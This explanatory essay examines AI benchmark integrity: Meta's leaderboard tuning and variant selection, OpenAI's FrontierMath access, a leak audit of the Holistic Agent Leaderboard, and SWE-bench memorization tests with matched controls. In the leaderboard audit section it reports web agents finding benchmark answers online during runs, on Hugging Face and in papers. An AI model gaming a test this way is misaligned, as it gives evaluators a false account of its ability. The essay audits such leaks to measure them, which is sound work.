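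Llama 4's developer admitted the tuning, and outsiders saw its effect. For FrontierMath, the evidence shows only that OpenAI had an opportunity to use the test problems to raise its score. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding and kept mostly unpublished. In January 2025, after critics said the arrangement had not been made clear, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI for checking.

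This shows that OpenAI could have used the problems, but there is no public evidence that it trained on them. The gap between two published scores for its o3 model doesn't show that it did, because the gap has other possible explanations. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024, and Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released o3 the following April. Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or a better harness. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December, so part of the gap may have the same cause as Llama 4's.

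OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems and still use its models' scores to choose between versions, or collect training material in the fields of mathematics the problems cover. Comparing a model's results on the problems OpenAI has with its results on those Epoch AI kept back would help show whether access had raised the score. The two groups would need to be equally difficult, and each would need enough problems to detect a modest gain.

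### Why probes and transcripts would miss it

A memorization probe looks for text that a model has learned, but most of these methods of raising a score don't require the model to learn any test text. Selecting a version doesn't change its weights, so they are the same whether it was the only version Meta tested or the best of 27. A model tuned to write friendly answers would also fail to complete a truncated test question, unless it had seen that question elsewhere.

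Fresh questions wouldn't reveal the tuning either, because most questions on Chatbot Arena are already new and voters would like the same style on the next set. Transcripts are a little more useful, since the ones LMArena published showed the long answers and emoticons. Arena can also adjust its rankings for features of style such as length and formatting, which helps to estimate how much style raised a score. Neither method can show whether a developer chose the style for the leaderboard or for its customers.

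The best evidence is the record of what a developer submitted. LMArena exposed the difference between the two Mavericks by testing the released one, and Singh and colleagues found the private variants by collecting contests from the site. Only Meta and the organisers could see those variants' scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score from private testing and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. If the organisers published all 27 of Meta's scores with their vote counts, anyone could compare the spread of the scores with what chance would produce and estimate how much of the highest score was luck.

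## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: testing the explanations side by side

Yang and colleagues audited a whole leaderboard, whereas most of the audits so far began with a particular suspicion, such as a leaked question or a copied fix. For each benchmark, they asked separately whether the answers could have entered a model's training data, whether an agent could have looked them up during the run, and whether the harness could have leaked them. They then retested a well-known sign that models have memorized SWE-bench Verified.

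The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 test runs with nine models, and the transcripts are public. Princeton, which hosts HAL, has since paused adding new models.

### How the audit codes each route

| Route to the answers | Conditions for the route to be open |
|---|---|
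| Training | The tasks are public, their solutions are public, someone could link the two, and they appeared early enough to be in the model's training data |
| Retrieval during the run | The agent has a way to search, the prompt contains something to search for, and there is evidence that nothing blocks the route |
| Harness | In a particular version of the code, tasks, answers or hidden tests got into the prompts, examples, harness or grader's inputs |

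Yang and colleagues gave each route one of four labels. A route is "open" if there is evidence for every condition, or if they confirmed a leak through it. It is "partial" if the evidence supports only some of the conditions. It is "closed" only if complete evidence rules it out, and "unknown" if there is no evidence for any condition and not enough to rule the route out.

Under this rule, missing evidence never rules out an explanation. Suppose a web agent's transcripts are lost and nobody has reported that it looked up answers. Yang and colleagues would still treat lookup as possible, because an agent that had copied every answer would have left the same empty record.

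They assessed three routes for each of nine configurations, one per benchmark, which makes 27 assessments.

| Route | Open | Partial | Closed | Unknown | Confirmed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The lack of any "closed" label is weak evidence that answers leaked. Outsiders can rarely get complete evidence about a company's training data, so even a benchmark whose answers no model had seen probably wouldn't get the label. Similarly, all nine training routes are "partial" because nobody had established whether the tasks existed early enough to be in each model's training data. Eight of the nine met the other three conditions. Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, has no public answers but got the same label.

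The team also checked how easily a search engine finds the answers to SWE-bench Verified Mini, the 50-task version that HAL uses. They searched for 20 of the tasks twice each, once by ID and once by a distinctive phrase from the task's description. Of the 40 searches, 35 returned a page about the task in the top ten results. The solution was directly reachable in 7 searches and partly reachable in 23. An agent with web access could therefore often have found at least part of the fix, but these searches are not evidence that any agent on HAL did.

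### Four confirmed leaks

The four confirmed incidents were all harness leaks, on AssistantBench, SciCode, TAU-bench Airline and USACO, whose harness had put solutions in the prompt. Among the other five configurations, Yang and colleagues found no incident on ScienceAgentBench in the material they checked, and they could neither confirm nor rule out an incident on the remaining four.

The best-documented leak is in TAU-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline customers. One of the benchmark's official agents comes with a file of worked examples to include in the prompt. After spending about $1,000 on runs with that agent, HAL's builders discovered that the file contained tasks from the test. They threw out the results, so the leak didn't inflate any score in HAL's published analysis.

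What happened on AssistantBench and SciCode is less clear, because Yang and colleagues list those incidents without explaining what leaked. Their definition of a harness leak includes answers in the grader's inputs, which the agent may never see. For AssistantBench, they rated the correct answer's visibility to the agent as "partial." Without a rerun, nobody can tell whether either leak raised a score.

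Harness leaks are the easiest kind of leak for an outsider to confirm, because the harness's code is public, while developers usually keep their training data private. Finding them doesn't show that they are the main problem on HAL.

The audit may also have missed some lookups. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found a correct answer online, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In at least two of them, the agent didn't use the answer. That may explain why Yang and colleagues confirmed no retrieval incident on AssistantBench, but they don't discuss the cases, and their definition of an incident seems to require only that an answer reach the agent. They do explain why they left a similar finding open on GAIA, a test of web research. HAL's records list 29 visits by a general-purpose agent to copies of that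 benchmark, but the audit covered a different agent.

The incident findings also depended heavily on who was coding. Two of the researchers independently answered 13 questions about each of the nine configurations, 117 in all, and gave the same answer to 90 (76.9%). They agreed on all nine training labels but on only six each for retrieval and the harness. They agreed on whether an incident had occurred, and through which route, for only four configurations. To settle the 27 disagreements, one researcher proposed an answer to each, and the other accepted 26 of them. Accepting a colleague's proposal isn't the same as giving an independent second opinion. A different pair of coders might well have confirmed three incidents or six.

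### Naming the file without seeing the code

Even if the answers could have reached a model's training data, the model may not have learned them. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs that models had. It gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. Without seeing the code or a list of files, the models still named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with o3 doing best.

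Liang and colleagues compared this with 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. According to the paper's text, every model scored 53% or lower on these tasks, but its chart shows two models slightly higher. Some issues mention the file by name, so the team also scored the models without those issues. Without them, GPT-4.1 scored 56% on SWE-bench Verified and 35% on the other projects.

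The obvious objection is that the right file may be easier to guess in some projects than in others, whether or not the model has seen the projects' bugs before. In a well-organized project, a model can guess the file from the topic. Django's rules for valid usernames, for example, are in a file called validators.py.

Liang and colleagues partly anticipated this by testing the models on 217 mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects. The models did worse on those too. In the paper's chart, GPT-4.1 falls from 63% to 43%, though the text gives higher scores for the newer issues. But newer issues concern later versions of the code, which a model may know less well. Nobody had screened them for clarity either, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had removed badly described tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a clear description makes it easier to guess the file.

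*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2026) reports a much larger gap from a similar experiment. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that needed changing for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 12% to 17% in three other sets of issues. Most of the projects differed here too, and the number of files per fix may also have differed, which matters when a model has to name them all. When the researchers added a list of the project's files, Claude named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87% of the issues in one of the other sets. It named all the correct files for 76% and 43%, respectively. If fixes in that other set touch more files, they would produce this pattern even without memorization.

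### Pairing each task with another bug fix

Yang and colleagues addressed the objection by comparing each task with another bug fix from the same project. They started with 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and collected 5,172 possible controls, all bug fixes that had a linked issue and were not in any version of SWE-bench. Developers had merged the two fixes in each pair within a year of each other. The number of files changed could differ by at most one, and the length of the linked issues by at most 200 words. A program then chose the most closely matched set of pairs within each project. It found a control for 199 of the 200 tasks, and the team finalized the pairs before looking at any model's answers.

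They next removed 98 pairs in which either issue gave the answer away. 31.7% of benchmark issues and 28.6% of controls included the path or name of a file that needed fixing. The team removed whole pairs because removing only the leaky issues would have left others without a match. They removed one more pair because both of its issues described the same bug. That left 100 pairs from ten projects.

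Each model could name up to three files, and an answer counted as correct if it included one that the real fix had changed.

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Controls | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 | −7 to 21 |

The intervals are wide because only some of the pairs carry information about the gap. If a model gets both members of a pair right, or both wrong, that pair favors neither side. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which the model was right only on the benchmark task, $c$ the number in which it was right only on the control, and $n$ the total. The gap is $(a-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

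$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(a+c) - \frac{(a-c)^2}{n}}$$

Values of $a = 28$ and $c = 18$ reproduce GPT-4.1's published result. The gap is 10 points and the standard error is 6.7, which gives a margin of about 13 points either way. A fair coin tossed 46 times would give a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 about 18% of the time.

### Why the result is inconclusive

GPT-4.1's interval includes zero, but that doesn't show there is no gap. The measured gap of 10 points is halfway between 0 and 20, so a true gap of 20 points would explain it about as well as no gap would (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Liang and colleagues found a gap of 21 points for the same model after a similar filter, so the matched test barely helps to decide whether their gap came from differences between projects.

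The experiment was also too small to settle the question. If the true gap were 10 points, a study of this size would have about a one-in-three chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 350 pairs. The filter for file names would remove about half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so even an audit of the whole benchmark would not yield enough pairs.

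Pairs from the same project may also resemble one another, so the 100 pairs may contain less information than 100 independent pairs would. When the team gave each of the ten projects equal weight, the interval for GPT-4.1 widened to between −12 and 33 points.

One result suggests a real gap. GPT-4.1's gap was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30, when only the first file it named was counted, which is closer to what Liang and colleagues measured. But this was one of several secondary measures, and its interval included zero when the projects were weighted equally. The gap was positive for both models on all four measures, but these eight results are weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be, because the measures score the same answers in different ways.

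Even a precise gap of zero wouldn't have shown that the models had no memory of the benchmark. The controls are also public, and all predate GPT-4.1's training cutoff of June 2024, so the model may have seen those fixes too. The test can only detect memory of the benchmark beyond what a model remembers of other old bugs in the same projects, and if it remembered both equally well, the gap would be zero. GPT-4.1 found a correct file for 61% of the controls without seeing any code, so it knew these projects or could guess their layout.

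A clear gap wouldn't have proved memorization either, because the benchmark's issues had passed OpenAI's review for clarity and the controls had not, and the matching didn't account for that difference. Naming a file is also only the first step in fixing a bug, so neither result would show how much SWE-bench scores were inflated.

The result covers only two models, neither of which wrote out its reasoning first, and only Python projects. After the team removed issues that named a file, the remaining ones were mostly short, averaging 172 words compared with 328 for those removed. The newest coding models may have memorized much more or much less than these two.

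Chen and colleagues disguised the original projects, so they didn't need to find matching ones. Their results also suggest that models are already familiar with the original code. Agents took more actions in the disguised projects, and 82% to 84% of the extra actions went to exploring the code. But agents also needed more actions in disguised projects when the issues dated from after the models' release, so some of the extra exploration may simply be due to unfamiliar names.

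### Why the code-reproduction scorer failed

Reproducing a fix is better evidence of memorization than naming the right file. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions each fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured overlap, the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appear in the real fixed code. Claude Opus 4's overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

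Much of that overlap has nothing to do with the fix, because a fix often changes only a few lines of a function. Liang and colleagues also compared the model's code with the old, faulty version. Claude's overlap with that version was 28.7%, only 6.2 points below its 34.9% overlap with the fixed code, so most of the overlap comes from code that was there before the fix or that any version of the function would contain. They acknowledge that overlap is a noisy measure, since any correct solution will share some text with the original.

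Yang and colleagues tried a stricter scorer. They gave each model the issue and the path of one file that needed changing, and asked for the key change. The scorer counted a reply as recall only if it contained a distinctive line added by the real fix, copied exactly except for spacing. A distinctive line had to have at least 30 characters and eight tokens, and comments and imports didn't count. Many fixes contain no such line, so only 42 of the 199 pairs were usable. Across both models, the scorer flagged 3 of 168 replies.

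Before relying on those three, two of the researchers read a sample of replies without knowing which came from the benchmark and judged whether each contained code specific to the real fix.

| Model | Replies judged | Showed recall, according to the readers | Of those, flagged by the scorer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

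The scorer missed four of the five replies that the readers considered recall, and two of its three flags were wrong. It had looked more reliable in an earlier check, raising no false alarms when the team compared replies with fixes for other tasks in the same project. But that check was too easy, because a reply about one bug is unlikely to contain a line from the fix for another.

With only five examples of recall, the scorer's true detection rate is very uncertain. For GPT-4.1 it could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The readers also knew which replies the scorer had flagged. This might have influenced them, although they still rejected two of its three flags. The team drew no conclusion from the scorer's results and called them a failure of measurement, not evidence that models rarely reproduce fixes.

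Reporting the raw scores would have been misleading. Suppose a model recalls the fix for 10% of the benchmark tasks and 5% of the controls, and the scorer catches one recall in five. With 42 tasks in each group, the scorer would flag fewer than one reply per group on average. A careless auditor would see almost no flags and report that the model had memorized nothing, even though it recalled twice as many benchmark fixes as control fixes.

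The failure of one strict scorer doesn't invalidate the looser overlap scores of Liang and colleagues, which can detect fixes that a model remembers only roughly. But code that any competent programmer would write can also score high on overlap. Liang and colleagues didn't report how often people agreed that high overlap meant recall, so it is hard to know how much of the gap between 34.9% and 18.2% reflects memory. OpenAI's memory probe, in which a judge model rated how much each reply revealed, also needs to be checked against human judgment.

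Five known cases of recall are far too few for that check, because estimating a scorer's detection rate to within 10 points would take about 100. Auditors could produce them by training an open model on a known set of fixes, as other researchers have done with test questions. They could then count how many of the fixes reproduced by the model the scorer catches.
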